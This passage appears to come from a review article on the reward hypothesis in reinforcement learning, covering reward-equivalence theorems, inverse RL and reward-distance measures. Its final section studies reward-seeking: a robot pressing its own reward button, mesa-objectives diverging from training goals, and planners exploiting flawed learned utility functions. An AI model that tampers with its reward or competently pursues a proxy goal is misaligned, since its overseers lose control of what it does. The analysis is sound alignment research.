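The goal is also odd, because always choosing 1 never gives a lower total than choosing the opposite, and half the time it gives a higher one. An agent with a weight above 2 therefore turns down extra reward to make its total more predictable.

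A designer who cares about risk can often use a function of the total reward instead. Abel and Ho cite work by Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) on "stock-augmented" methods, which add a running record of the reward so far, called the stock, to the state. These methods suit goals such as keeping a return within a range. In the example, the designer could give a utility of 1 if the final total is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise. An agent that knows its running total can pursue this goal with a Markov reward given at the end. Because the goal is an expected utility, a mixture of two policies again gets the average of their scores.

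The opposite failure occurs when a mixture is better than either of its parts. In *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026) study goals that depend on how often an agent visits each state and takes each action, such as exploring all states as evenly as possible or matching the frequencies of an expert's actions. In general, no fixed reward function can represent these goals, and the best policy may have to be random.

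Suppose an expert takes action a 70% of the time and action b 30% of the time, and the agent's score is minus the sum of the squared differences between its action frequencies and the expert's. Always choosing a scores −0.18, always choosing b scores −0.98, and mixing them 70 to 30 scores 0. Under a fixed reward, the mixture could not score higher than both always choosing a and always choosing b.

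An algorithm can still use rewards if it keeps changing them. Lin and colleagues calculate a "pseudo-reward" for each action, the rate at which the score would rise if the agent took that action more often. When the agent takes a and b 50% of the time each, the pseudo-reward is +0.4 for a and −0.4 for b, so training makes a more frequent. At 70% a and 30% b, both are 0. For a class of environments with known features, they prove that the number of attempts needed to come within ε of the best score grows roughly as 1/ε², the same rate as with ordinary rewards. The score may also fall short by an additional error that depends on the available policies. In this respect, a goal that no fixed reward expresses can be about as easy to learn as one that a fixed reward does express.

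### Strict priorities, possibilities and disagreement

A designer may want safety to take absolute priority over speed. This is a lexicographic goal, which drops continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues show that if such preferences are memoryless, the earlier formula survives with lists in place of numbers:

u(t·τ) = r(t) + Γ(t)u(τ)

Here r(t) is a list of rewards in order of priority, and Γ(t) is a matrix that rescales the utilities of what follows. A lower-priority entry may depend on a higher-priority one, but not the other way round.

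A single number can only approximate this. Suppose the reward is −1,000,000 for a crash and −1 for each minute of delay. An agent that can save a minute by accepting a one-in-two-million chance of a crash will do so, because the risk lowers its expected reward by only 0.5, while the saved minute raises it by 1. A larger crash penalty only reduces the risk the agent will accept for that minute. If the designer knows the environment and it has finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty makes the right policy optimal, because there is a smallest nonzero difference in crash risk between deterministic policies. For an unknown environment, no penalty is certain to be large enough.

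In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate derived conditions for when a Markov reward can express a goal from each of the three classes in the title, and found that in most cases it can't. Modal goals concern what an agent could do as well as what it does, for example that it should always be able to return to its starting point. A designer can penalise the states from which there is no way back, but has to know the environment to list those states in advance.

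A group's majority preferences can violate transitivity even when each person's preferences satisfy it. Developers often train a language model's reward model on many people's comparisons between pairs of answers. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

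In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use such a cycle to show how the usual training method fails. The method converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that people prefer one answer to the other, and a probability of ⅔ requires a difference of ln 2, about 0.69. The three differences around the cycle would have to add up to about 2.08, but they always add up to zero, for the same reason that undiscounted potentials cancel around a loop. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

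Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's error into two parts. The first arises because the model's internal features don't distinguish between answers that people rank differently, and the second because no reward fits the pooled preferences. Better features reduce the first part but can increase the second by revealing more cycles. In the example, a model whose features don't distinguish A from C predicts 50% for every pair, and so does a model whose features do, so their total error is the same.

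In experiments on synthetic data and three sets of real preferences, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. An unrestricted scoring function could ignore extra features, so when adding them increases the error, the cause is presumably how the models are fitted in practice. Better features can't remove a preference cycle, so the developer still has to decide how to weigh the people who disagree.

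### What memory repairs, and what it costs

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reply that many of these failures come from a poorly chosen state. If the kitchen robot's state at dinner includes what it served for lunch, a reward of 1 for serving a different dish expresses the owner's goal. Bowling and colleagues note that a designer who sees more than the agent does can supply such a reward, and that a small machine with a finite memory can store what was served.

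| Goal | What fails without memory | With enough memory |
|---|---|---|
| Serve two different dishes | Memorylessness | A reward ranks all policies correctly |
| Keep the total within a range | Memorylessness | A reward ranks all policies correctly |
| Balance the mean against the variance | Memorylessness and independence | In the example, a reward makes the best policy optimal, but doesn't rank all policies correctly |
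| Keep an average within a limit | Independence and continuity | No general repair |
| Match an expert's frequencies | Independence | No general repair |
| Put safety strictly first | Continuity | No general repair |
| Follow the majority around a cycle | Transitivity | None |

The reply therefore works for goals that violate only memorylessness. When the state includes the whole history, every utility function over finite histories has a matching reward, and a goal needs to satisfy only the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for the reward hypothesis to hold. Some goals about an endless future still have no matching reward. Critics can answer that the hypothesis then has few implications for Markov rewards in a designer's original state, which were what made it interesting.

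How much memory a robot needs depends on the goal. A robot with 20 dishes that must never serve the same one twice in a row has to remember only the last dish, so 20 possible records are enough. If it must not repeat any dish until it has served all 20, it has to remember which ones it has already served, and there are 2²⁰ possible sets of those, about a million. If it has to keep the numbers of fish and meat dishes equal over an unlimited time, no finite number of records is enough.

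Pitis gives a general way to construct the smallest sufficient state, which is to group all histories that end in the same state and leave the agent with the same preferences about the future. He notes that there may be infinitely many groups even if the environment has finitely many states. Abel and colleagues give the rapid growth in the number of histories as one reason to study Markov rewards first, since an agent that treats each history as a new situation can't learn much from experience.

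The agent also needs access to the memory. Suppose the reward at dinner depends on what the robot served at lunch, but the robot's state doesn't record this, and it has served fish at half of its lunches. Fish and meat at dinner then each have a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1. The reward function expresses the owner's goal exactly, but the robot can't tell at dinner which dish will earn the reward.

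## 2022 to 2024: when two rewards rank every policy alike

If one reward function expresses a goal, infinitely many others do too. Multiplying every reward by 3 doesn't change the ranking of policies. Neither does potential-based shaping or S'-redistribution, in which the designer might, for example, move reward between the prospecting robot's slips and safe arrivals without changing the expected reward for climbing. Skalse and colleagues identified which changes preserve many other features of a reward, but they left the policy ordering for future work.

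Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if some combination of potential-based shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. The theorem assumes a fixed discount factor, finitely many states and actions, and no unreachable states.

### Why these changes preserve the ordering

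Each of the three changes has a simple effect on the value of a policy:

- Multiplying all rewards by a positive number c multiplies every policy's value by c.
- Shaping lowers every policy's value by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state.
- S'-redistribution keeps the expected reward of every action in every state, so it doesn't change any policy's value.

Together, the three effects turn each policy's value v into av + b, where a is positive and both a and b are the same for every policy, so they can't change the order of the policies. The argument also covers policies that remember the past, because none of the effects depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

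### Why no other change does

The other half of the proof uses discounted visit frequencies. The frequency of an action in a state is the expected number of times a policy takes that action there, where an action taken after t steps counts as γ^t. A robot that climbs and then drills has a frequency of 1 for climbing, because it climbs at once, and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for drilling, because it reaches the ridge one step later with probability 0.8.

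| Policy | Dig | Climb | Drill | Scan | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dig | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Climb, then drill | 0 | 1 | 0.72 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Climb, then scan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.72 | 1.88 |
| Toss a fair coin every time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 3.02 |

The value is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the expected reward of that action (2, −1, 10 and 4), so it is a linear function of the frequencies.

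The frequencies must satisfy one equation for each state. Here, the frequencies of digging and climbing add up to 1, and those of drilling and scanning add up to 0.72 times the frequency of climbing. With two equations, the four frequencies can vary in only two dimensions. If a policy gives every action some probability, small changes to it can shift the frequencies in any direction that keeps both equations true.

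Now suppose that two rewards rank all policies alike.

1. Each reward makes value a linear function on the same region of frequencies. If the contour lines of the two functions crossed, moving along a contour of one would keep the first value constant while changing the second. The contours must therefore coincide, and both functions must rise in the same direction. It follows that one value is always a times the other plus b, with a positive a.
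2. Scaling the second reward by a, and giving every starting state a potential of −b, removes this difference. Both rewards now give every policy exactly the same value.
3. It remains to find the changes in expected reward that leave every value as it is. For the robot, the reward for digging can't change, because one policy does nothing but dig. If drilling loses some amount r, climbing must gain 0.72r to make up for it, and scanning must then lose r too. This is shaping with a potential of r on the ridge and 0 in the valley.
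4. If two rewards agree on the expected reward of every action, they differ only by S'-redistribution, by definition.

For an environment with n states, Skalse and Abate complete the third step by counting dimensions. The reward changes that leave every value unchanged form a space of n − 1 dimensions. The changes produced by shaping with potentials that average zero over the starting states lie in this space and also span n − 1 dimensions, so they make up the whole space.

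### How little of a reward matters

If we shape the robot's reward with a potential of 2 in the valley and 4 on the ridge, the expected rewards become 0 for digging, −0.12 for climbing, 6 for drilling and 0 for scanning. The values of the three deterministic policies become 0, 4.2 and −0.12, each 2 lower than before. Dividing the rewards by 6 gives −0.02 for climbing and 1 for drilling. The robot has infinitely many policies, because it can choose actions with any probabilities, but their complete ranking depends only on the number −0.02 and the fact that drilling is better than scanning.

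The same calculation works for bigger environments. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function on (state, action, next state) has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 entries.

- The expected rewards are only 10 × 4 = 40 numbers, so S'-redistribution accounts for the other 360 dimensions.
- The potential can take any value in each of the 10 states, which removes 10 more.
- The 30 that remain, or 10 × (4 − 1), affect the policy ordering. One of them is only the overall scale, so 29 numbers are enough to fix the order.

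The set of best policies contains much less information about the reward than the full policy ordering does. The possible orderings form a continuum, but rewards fall into a finite number of classes according to which actions they make best. In each state, the best actions can be any of the 15 non-empty subsets of the four actions, so ten states give 15¹⁰ classes, or about 577 billion.

### Other kinds of equivalence

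The next table compares the theorem with the results of Skalse and colleagues. In every row, the designer can also freely change rewards for steps that can never happen.

| What stays the same | Changes that preserve it |
|---|---|
| The return of every history | Shaping with a potential of 0 at every starting state |
| The ranking of all lotteries over histories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; positive scaling |
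| The ranking of histories by return | At least the changes in the row above, and more in some environments |
| The value of every policy | Shaping with a potential that averages 0 over the starting states; S'-redistribution |
| The ranking of policies | Any shaping; S'-redistribution; positive scaling |
| The best policies | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |

The second row restates, in terms of rewards, the von Neumann–Morgenstern result that utility is unique up to a positive factor and an added constant. If the utility of a history is its return, multiplying utility by the factor means scaling the reward by it, and adding a constant b means giving every starting state a potential of −b. The potentials of all other states only determine how the reward is spread over the steps, which a utility function over complete histories doesn't represent.

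Ranking policies constrains a reward function less than ranking lotteries does. Different starting states may have different potentials, because a policy doesn't affect where it starts. S'-redistribution is also allowed, because only some of the possible lotteries are available in the environment, as with the robot's slips.

For the last row, a designer can pick any number as the new best value of each state. The best actions must then earn exactly enough to reach that value, and all other actions must fall short by any amount. For example, if the new best value is 1 both in the valley and on the ridge, drilling must give 1 and climbing must give 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 on average. Digging and scanning can each give 0.99 or −1,000, and climbing and drilling is still the best policy.

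The ranking of histories doesn't fit on a single scale from stronger to weaker. If the reward for drilling is 4.1 instead of 10, a robot that climbs and drills gets a return of −1 + 0.9 × 4.1 = 2.69. That is still the highest return, ahead of 2.6 for scanning, 2 for digging and −1 for slipping, so the ranking of the four histories is unchanged. But the policy of climbing and drilling now has an expected return of only −1 + 0.72 × 4.1 = 1.95, which makes digging the best policy. A complete and correct ranking of histories is therefore not enough to find the best policy when outcomes depend on chance.

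### When the environment changes

Suppose an action leads to two states with a probability of 1/2 each. One reward function gives 1 for both states, and another gives 2 for the first state and 0 for the second. Both have an expected reward of 1, so they are equivalent at these probabilities. If the probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1, the expected rewards are 1 and 1.8. An alternative with a certain reward of 1.5 under both functions is then better than the action under the first function and worse under the second.

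Skalse and colleagues proved that this gap has no limit. For any number, some reward function that is equivalent at the old probabilities has that number as its expected reward at the new ones. In the example, rewards of 124.75 in the first state and −122.75 in the second still average 1 at equal odds, but they average 100 at 0.9 and 0.1. If the probabilities shift only to 0.51 and 0.49, the rewards have to be 4,951 and −4,949 for the same effect. A small change in the environment is therefore dangerous only if very large rewards are possible.

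Making rewards depend only on the state and the action rules out S'-redistribution, but whether two rewards rank policies alike can still depend on the transition probabilities. The shaping term for an action then contains the average potential of the next state, which depends on those probabilities. The robot's short list of rewards (0, −0.12, 6 and 0) matches the original list only as long as 80% of climbs succeed. If only 10% succeed, the total is higher for digging than for climbing and drilling under the original rewards (2 to −0.1), but higher for climbing and drilling under the short list (0.42 to 0).

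Shaping designed for one discount factor can reverse the order of two policies under another. In the earlier example with A and B, shaping for γ = 0.9 gave a reward of 4 for going straight to the goal, 5 for the step to B and 0 for the step from B to the goal. If the agent's actual discount factor is 0.7, the direct route is better under the original reward, with a return of 8 against 7 for the route through B. The shaped returns are 4 and 5, so the route through B now ranks higher. The order changes because the agent gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the potential when it arrives in B, but the 10 it loses a step later is discounted to 7, which adds a net 2 to the return of that route.

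Any mismatch between the two discount factors can change the best policy if the potential is large enough. Skalse and Abate found an exception only for environments in which the agent's actions never affect the next state.

| Change in the environment | Shaping | S'-redistribution | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different transition probabilities | Still safe | Not safe | Still safe |
| Different discount factor | Not safe | Still safe | Still safe |
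| Different starting states, the same for all policies | Still safe | Still safe | Still safe |

The first row treats the shaping term as a reward that depends on the next state. Skalse and Abate give an example of two reward functions that rank policies alike for all transition probabilities, but can't be turned into each other by shaping and scaling. One gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state if the agent stays there, and 0.5 if it moves to a second state. The other reward function swaps these two numbers, and both give 0 everywhere else. Under both, a policy's value is its frequency of taking this action, multiplied by a number between 0.5 and 1 that depends only on the transition probabilities. Both therefore rank policies by how often they take the action, whatever the probabilities are.

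In the last row, all policies must share the new starting states. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proves that shaping is guaranteed to preserve the preference between two behaviours if and only if both have the same probability of starting in each state. Otherwise some potential reverses the preference, as when shaping made a trip from A look better than a trip from B. Someone who asks people to compare recordings of an agent should therefore show them recordings that start in the same state.

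### Inferring a reward from behaviour

These results matter most when an algorithm has to infer the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that explains how a person or another agent behaves. It needs an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour, and the simplest is that the agent always acts optimally. Under that assumption, if a robot always climbs and drills, we can infer that these are the best actions, but not whether digging is better than climbing and scanning.

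An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward function than one that always acts optimally. A common assumption is that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it usually chooses the better action and makes large mistakes less often than small ones. The odds of it choosing one action over another are e^(β × difference in value), where each value assumes optimal behaviour afterwards and β measures how reliably the agent chooses the better action.

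For the robot, climbing is worth 6.2 and digging 2, a difference of 4.2. On the ridge, drilling is worth 6 more than scanning. With β = 0.5, the robot climbs rather than digs at odds of e^2.1, or about 8 to 1, and drills rather than scans at about 20 to 1. An observer who knows β can work backwards from these odds:

1. The logarithms of the odds, divided by β, give the differences 4.2 and 6.
2. The observer can set the rewards for digging and scanning to 0, because shaping makes these two numbers arbitrary. Drilling then gets 6.
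3. Climbing has to be worth 4.2 in total. The prospect of drilling contributes 0.72 × 6 = 4.32, so the reward for climbing itself is −0.12.

The observer can't recover the original rewards, but has found everything that affects the ranking of policies, as well as the rewards' scale. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in general, Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and S'-redistribution. The same holds under another standard assumption, that the agent maximises its return plus a bonus for varied behaviour.

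If the observer wrongly takes β to be 1, the inferred differences are 2.1 and 3, which changes only the scale. But if the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.85 instead of 0.9, the prospect of drilling seems to contribute only 0.85 × 0.8 × 6 = 4.08, so the inferred reward for climbing is +0.12. The observer then wrongly concludes that climbing and scanning is better than digging. Assuming that 75% of climbs succeed instead of 80% leads to the same mistake.

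Skalse and Abate worked out how far behaviour can depart from the Boltzmann assumption before the inference fails. The inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward as long as the agent takes the best actions most often in every state. It is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if the agent is Boltzmann-rational, though β may differ from the assumed value. If the inference instead assumes that the agent is perfectly optimal, any departure from that assumption can make it fail.

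People depart from these assumptions in known ways. In a longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite research suggesting that people discount the future hyperbolically, which means that their impatience falls as the delay grows instead of staying constant. They also report a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that preferring the simplest joint explanation isn't enough to learn both how a person chooses and what the person wants from the same data, because degenerate explanations always remain. For example, a person who likes climbing and chooses well would behave the same way as one who hates climbing and always chooses the worst option, since both would always climb.

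Watching an agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity. Suppose an observer has somehow learned that the action with two possible next states has an expected reward of 1 in an environment where the states are equally likely, and 1.8 in another where the first state has probability 0.9. The rewards must then be 2 for the first state and 0 for the second. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar things undetermined, so combining them often helps less.

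### Inferring a reward from comparisons

Developers can also show people two histories and ask which is better. A judge who never makes mistakes would reveal only the order of the robot's four histories, which isn't enough to find the best policy. A judge who sometimes errs can reveal more, because how often they pick the better history can show how far apart the returns are. If the judge picks the better history with odds of e^(difference in return), they will prefer a return of 2.6 to one of 2 about 65% of the time, but 8 to 2 about 99.8% of the time.

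Skalse and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons of this kind, an algorithm can determine the reward up to shaping whose potential is the same at every starting state. If the judge also compares fragments of histories, the algorithm can rule out even shaping, because comparing a single step with no step at all reveals the reward for that step. They caution that these results depend heavily on exactly how the judge makes mistakes. If people answer consistently whenever they see any difference, the frequency of their answers doesn't reveal the size of that difference.

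Comparisons of histories are a better basis than behaviour for inferring a reward when the transition probabilities change. The judge sees what happened, so a slip and a safe arrival get separate rewards, and S'-redistribution can't hide an error in either. The inferred reward therefore still ranks policies correctly at the new probabilities, provided that the discount factor is the same and no step becomes possible that the judge could never have seen.

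### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

An inferred reward is rarely exactly equivalent to the true one, so developers need a measure of how different two rewards are. Treating the rewards as lists of numbers and taking the ordinary distance between them is misleading. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it far from the original but doesn't change how it ranks policies. Two tiny rewards, one the negative of the other, are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

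*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, a 2024 paper by Skalse and Abate, uses a measure called STARC, which Skalse, Abate and others had introduced earlier. It brings both rewards into a standard form before comparing them, much as one reduces two fractions to their lowest terms:

1. From all the rewards that shaping and S'-redistribution can produce from the original, take the one with the smallest length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries).
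2. Divide it by its length, unless it is zero.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

For example, a kitchen robot might have only one state and choose among three dishes at every step. Shaping can only add the same constant to all three rewards, so the shortest version has an average of zero. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 become −1, 0 and 1, and dividing these by their length, √2, gives about −0.71, 0 and 0.71.

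| Rewards for the three dishes | STARC distance from 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 | 0 |
| 1, 2.9, 3 | 0.24 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.5 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 |

The distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike. The second row ranks the dishes correctly but has a positive distance because it ranks some mixtures of them wrongly. Under the original rewards, always serving the second dish and choosing at random between the first and the third are equally good, but with a reward of 2.9 for the second dish, always serving it is clearly better.

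EPIC, an earlier measure that Adam Gleave and others proposed in 2021, also ignores shaping and scaling. But it doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it generally treats rewards that differ by S'-redistribution as different. EPIC is therefore the stricter test and a better fit for a reward that will be used with other transition probabilities. STARC is the right measure for a fixed environment. Jenner and colleagues used the analogy with potentials in physics to derive another way to choose one representative from all the rewards that differ only by shaping.

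In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct policy ordering. They tested this with STARC, and their 2024 results show that it isn't guaranteed. Any error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities, however small, can put the inferred reward at least about 0.5 away from the true one, which is about the distance produced by swapping the two best dishes in the table. This holds under all three standard assumptions about behaviour.

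The proofs use extreme rewards. If the discount factor is wrong by 0.001, a state needs a potential of 10,000 before each visit is overvalued or undervalued by 10. As Skalse and Abate note, a designer who can rule out such rewards in advance might avoid the worst cases, but only if the true reward isn't among those ruled out. A 2021 experimental study by Lawrence Chan and others, which Skalse and Abate cite, confirmed that wrong assumptions about behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but also found that better assumptions reduce them.

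Very different rewards can also produce almost the same behaviour. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 that values one action 0.001 more than another chooses it 50.025% of the time. If the preference were reversed, the agent would choose that action 49.975% of the time. The two rewards are at the maximum STARC distance of 1, but an observer would need millions of choices to tell them apart. Skalse and Abate proved that every assumption under which behaviour changes continuously with the reward has this weakness. Mistaking one reward for the other is less serious than the distance suggests, since an agent that barely prefers one action loses little if it gets the other. The distance doesn't reflect this small loss because STARC removes the rewards' scale.

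### Checking a reward against a person's ranking

EPIC and STARC compare two rewards, so they can't test a reward against preferences that nobody has written down as a reward function. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues instead compares a reward with a person's ranking of behaviours. When there are no ties, it is the share of pairs of behaviours that the person and the reward rank the same way, minus the share they rank differently. It ranges from −1 to 1.

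In one of their examples, a self-driving car gets a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A 90% chance of a safe trip with a 10% chance of a crash then averages 4, which ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings of these four options match on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

Scaling the reward doesn't affect the coefficient, and neither does shaping if the behaviours in each pair start alike. But the coefficient depends on which behaviours the person ranks. If someone ranks only the robot's four individual histories, the reward of 4.1 for drilling has a coefficient of 1, the maximum, although it makes the wrong policy best. The robot's redistributed reward, which gives −2 for a safe arrival and +3 for a slip, has a coefficient of 0, although it ranks every policy correctly.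 Its returns are 7 for drilling, 3 for slipping, 2 for digging and 1.6 for scanning, so it agrees with the original on three pairs and disagrees on three. Both errors disappear if the person ranks the mixtures of histories that actual policies produce, which the definition allows.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. In the task, an agent in a small grid world has to find food and water, and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The participants saw a ranking of 12 histories and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. A choice counted as successful if the chosen function trained better agents.

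| Information about the two rewards | Success rate | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The reward functions only | 0.65 | 3.19 |
| Also the coefficient | 0.93 | 1.96 |
| Also the coefficient and a chart of the rankings | 0.95 | 1.83 |

The differences in success and workload were statistically significant. With the coefficient alone, participants took about half as long on average, but the time savings were not significant after correction for multiple tests. The times also exclude ranking the histories.

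Three participants chose perfectly without help, while six of the 11 did no better than chance. The ranking came from the task's performance measure, which stood in for a human expert, so it had none of the inconsistencies that a person's ranking might have. The participants chose between finished reward functions, and Muslimani and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the coefficient helps people write one from scratch or reconcile experts who disagree.

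## 2019 to 2026: whether a trained system pursues its reward

The theorems about reward functions compare policies, so they can show that a policy maximises a reward function R, but not that a system with this policy pursues R. Every deterministic policy maximises some reward function, such as one that rewards only the actions the policy takes. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees maximises a reward function of this kind, and so does a broken thermostat that never turns the heating on.

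A claim about what a system wants is a prediction about what it would do if R no longer coincided with the things that accompanied it in training. Suppose a supervisor trains a cleaning robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. During training, a robot that pursues reward would behave identically to one that pursues a clean floor. Now suppose the robot has to choose between binning rubbish while nobody is at the button and pressing the button itself while leaving the rubbish on the floor. The robot that pursues reward would press the button, and the one that pursues a clean floor would bin the rubbish.

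*Two notions of a goal* (2025) names two things that people confuse. A trained agent's success metric is the output of its reward function, and its target states are the states that its learned policy leads it to pursue.

### What reward does to a network

Many systems learn by policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. The policy is a neural network, and its parameters determine the probability of each action. In the basic version, according to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), training reinforces an action in proportion to the return that follows it:

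change in parameters = learning rate × return × direction that makes the action more likely

(The "direction" is the gradient of the logarithm of the action's probability.)

Suppose the prospecting robot has a single parameter θ, and in the valley it climbs with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) and otherwise digs. At θ = 0 it climbs half the time, and the direction is +0.5 for climbing and −0.5 for digging. The learning rate is 0.1, and the robot always drills when it reaches the ridge.

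| What happens | Probability | Return | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbs and drills | 0.4 | 8 | +0.40 |
| Climbs and slips | 0.1 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Digs | 0.5 | 2 | −0.10 |

On average, θ rises by 0.4 × 0.40 − 0.1 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.105, so the robot becomes more likely to climb. The reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier. The network never receives it as an input, and after training the designer can delete the reward function without changing what the robot does.

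Shaping the reward with a potential of 2 in the valley lowers all three returns by 2, and the changes in θ become +0.30, −0.15 and 0. Their average is 0.4 × 0.30 − 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.105, the same as before. This holds for networks of any size, because shaping leaves the exact advantages unchanged. Exact updates therefore produce the same network under the original reward and every shaped version of it.

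If training gave a network its reward function as a goal, this one network would need to have both the original reward and every shaped version of it as goals. At most it can have a goal that all the versions share. That goal could be reaching the ore or getting a high score under whatever scoring rule is used, and the mathematics of the update is consistent with either.

### Reward as a training signal

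*Utility ≠ Reward*, a 2019 essay by Vladimir Mikulik, starts from the difference between being optimised for something and optimising for it. Evolution optimised humans for replication, but if people wanted replication itself, far more of them would donate sperm or eggs. A bottle cap is also heavily optimised, but it pursues no goal. Mikulik uses "utility" loosely to mean whatever goal a system pursues, if it has one, without assuming that the system maximises an expected value.

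His main example is an agent rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze. In training, every exit door is red. The designer then freezes the policy and tests it in mazes with blue exits and red objects elsewhere. The agent might still find the exit, or it might twitch and walk into walls. It might also navigate competently to a red object in every maze, which would suggest that it has a goal other than the one the designer rewarded. Heading for doors and heading for red things produced the same return in the training mazes, so no update favoured one over the other.

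Mikulik also argues that reward can't be the policy's objective, because standard training uses reward only between actions, and a system can't pursue something it has no direct access to. That seems too strong, since Hibbard's model-based agent used its model of the world to pursue a variable it could never observe directly. A network that has learned how systems like it are trained could likewise pursue a reward it never receives as an input. The weaker conclusion that a trained policy doesn't necessarily pursue its reward is enough for the rest of his argument.

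The essay introduces a longer report from the same year, by Evan Hubinger, Mikulik, Joar Skalse and others, that defined terms for the problem. The base optimiser is the training process, and the base objective is what that process selects for. If the trained system pursues a goal, it is a mesa-optimiser and its goal is the mesa-objective. Outer alignment means that the base objective matches what people want, and inner alignment means that the mesa-objective matches the base objective. Turning a designer's utility function into an equivalent reward, as Armstrong did, can therefore help only with outer alignment.

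Mikulik expected the two objectives to differ by default, partly because many goals produce the same behaviour in training, and partly because a system with limited computing power may find a simple proxy easier to learn. Researchers could try to infer a system's goal from its behaviour, or examine how the network makes its decisions. Mikulik preferred the second approach, though he noted that nobody had a precise definition of what they would be looking for.

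A system might also reliably earn high reward without having any concept of reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) credits this point to Alex Turner, who made it in 2022. Turner argues that an update strengthens the computations that led to the reward. Someone who goes out for pizza thinks that the shop is nearby and that it is time to take out a wallet. When the pizza tastes good, the brain's reward strengthens those thoughts. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them.

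The same applies to the cleaning robot. While it is putting rubbish away, its network is presumably processing information about rubbish and bins, so each press of the button strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns that the button changes its network, it has no obvious reason to press it, because nothing has yet reinforced decisions made for the sake of the button. It even has a reason not to, since doing so would turn it into a robot that presses the button instead of putting rubbish away.

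Turner rejects the argument that training, by selecting for high reward, must produce systems that want it, since training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If every training room had blue walls, then by the same argument, robots would want blue walls. The theorems by which reinforcement learning converges to an optimal policy don't show that an agent will seize the reward button, even if that yields the most reward, because they require the agent to try every action often enough. An agent that never presses the button never learns from the result, much as people who never try a drug don't become addicted to it.

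Turner also denies that a reward function is a kind of utility function. Shaping partly supports this. In the example with A and B, the step from B to the goal had a reward of 10 before shaping and 0 afterwards, so neither number measures how good the step is. But the returns rank the policies correctly both before and after shaping. A designer can use a reward function to express preferences over policies even though, during training, each reward only strengthens or weakens whatever came before it.

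Turner limited the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world, and expected trained agents to care about reward to some lesser degree. In 2025, Turner made a larger concession, that language models can have thoughts about reward from the start of reinforcement learning because they have already learned from text that includes discussion of reward and training. Reinforcement learning may then strengthen those thoughts.

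### Learned utility functions

Some researchers doubt that anyone can write an explicit utility function for a complex goal, so giving one to a planning system may not avoid the problem. For example, a machine might be built to maximise the number of paperclips. If its utility function takes observations as input, paperclips it can't see don't count, and it may spend its time looking at the ones it has. If the function takes the machine's internal model as input, the function stops working when learning reorganises that model. These researchers conclude that advanced systems will have to learn their utility functions from examples, as they learn everything else.

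People could correct a learned function with more examples, but the function could also be wrong about unfamiliar cases, and a planner tends to find such errors. Suppose a planner can choose among 1,000 plans. The function rates 999 of them correctly, and the best of these is worth 1. The other plan is worthless, but the function rates it at 5. A planner that examines ten plans at random will choose the worthless one 1% of the time, while a planner that examines all 1,000 will always choose it.

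The optimistic reading is that a planner exploiting such errors would act incoherently, which would limit the harm it could do. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the best plan under any utility function is coherent by that function's standards, so the system would competently pursue some bizarre goal. The function might, for example, come to depend only on the system's own sensors, as AIXI's does. The objection seems right for a system that plans well, but the argument offers no measurements of how often learned functions fail in ways that produce such coherent behavior.

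Another commenter objected that the argument conflates several things that training can produce. A reward model inside an agent predicts rewards, but the agent can use the predictions for any purpose. For example, a student who knows that eating sweets after studying will strengthen the habit of studying can use this knowledge to study more. So evidence that a system predicts its reward is not enough to show that it pursues reward.

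### Why training might produce reward-seekers

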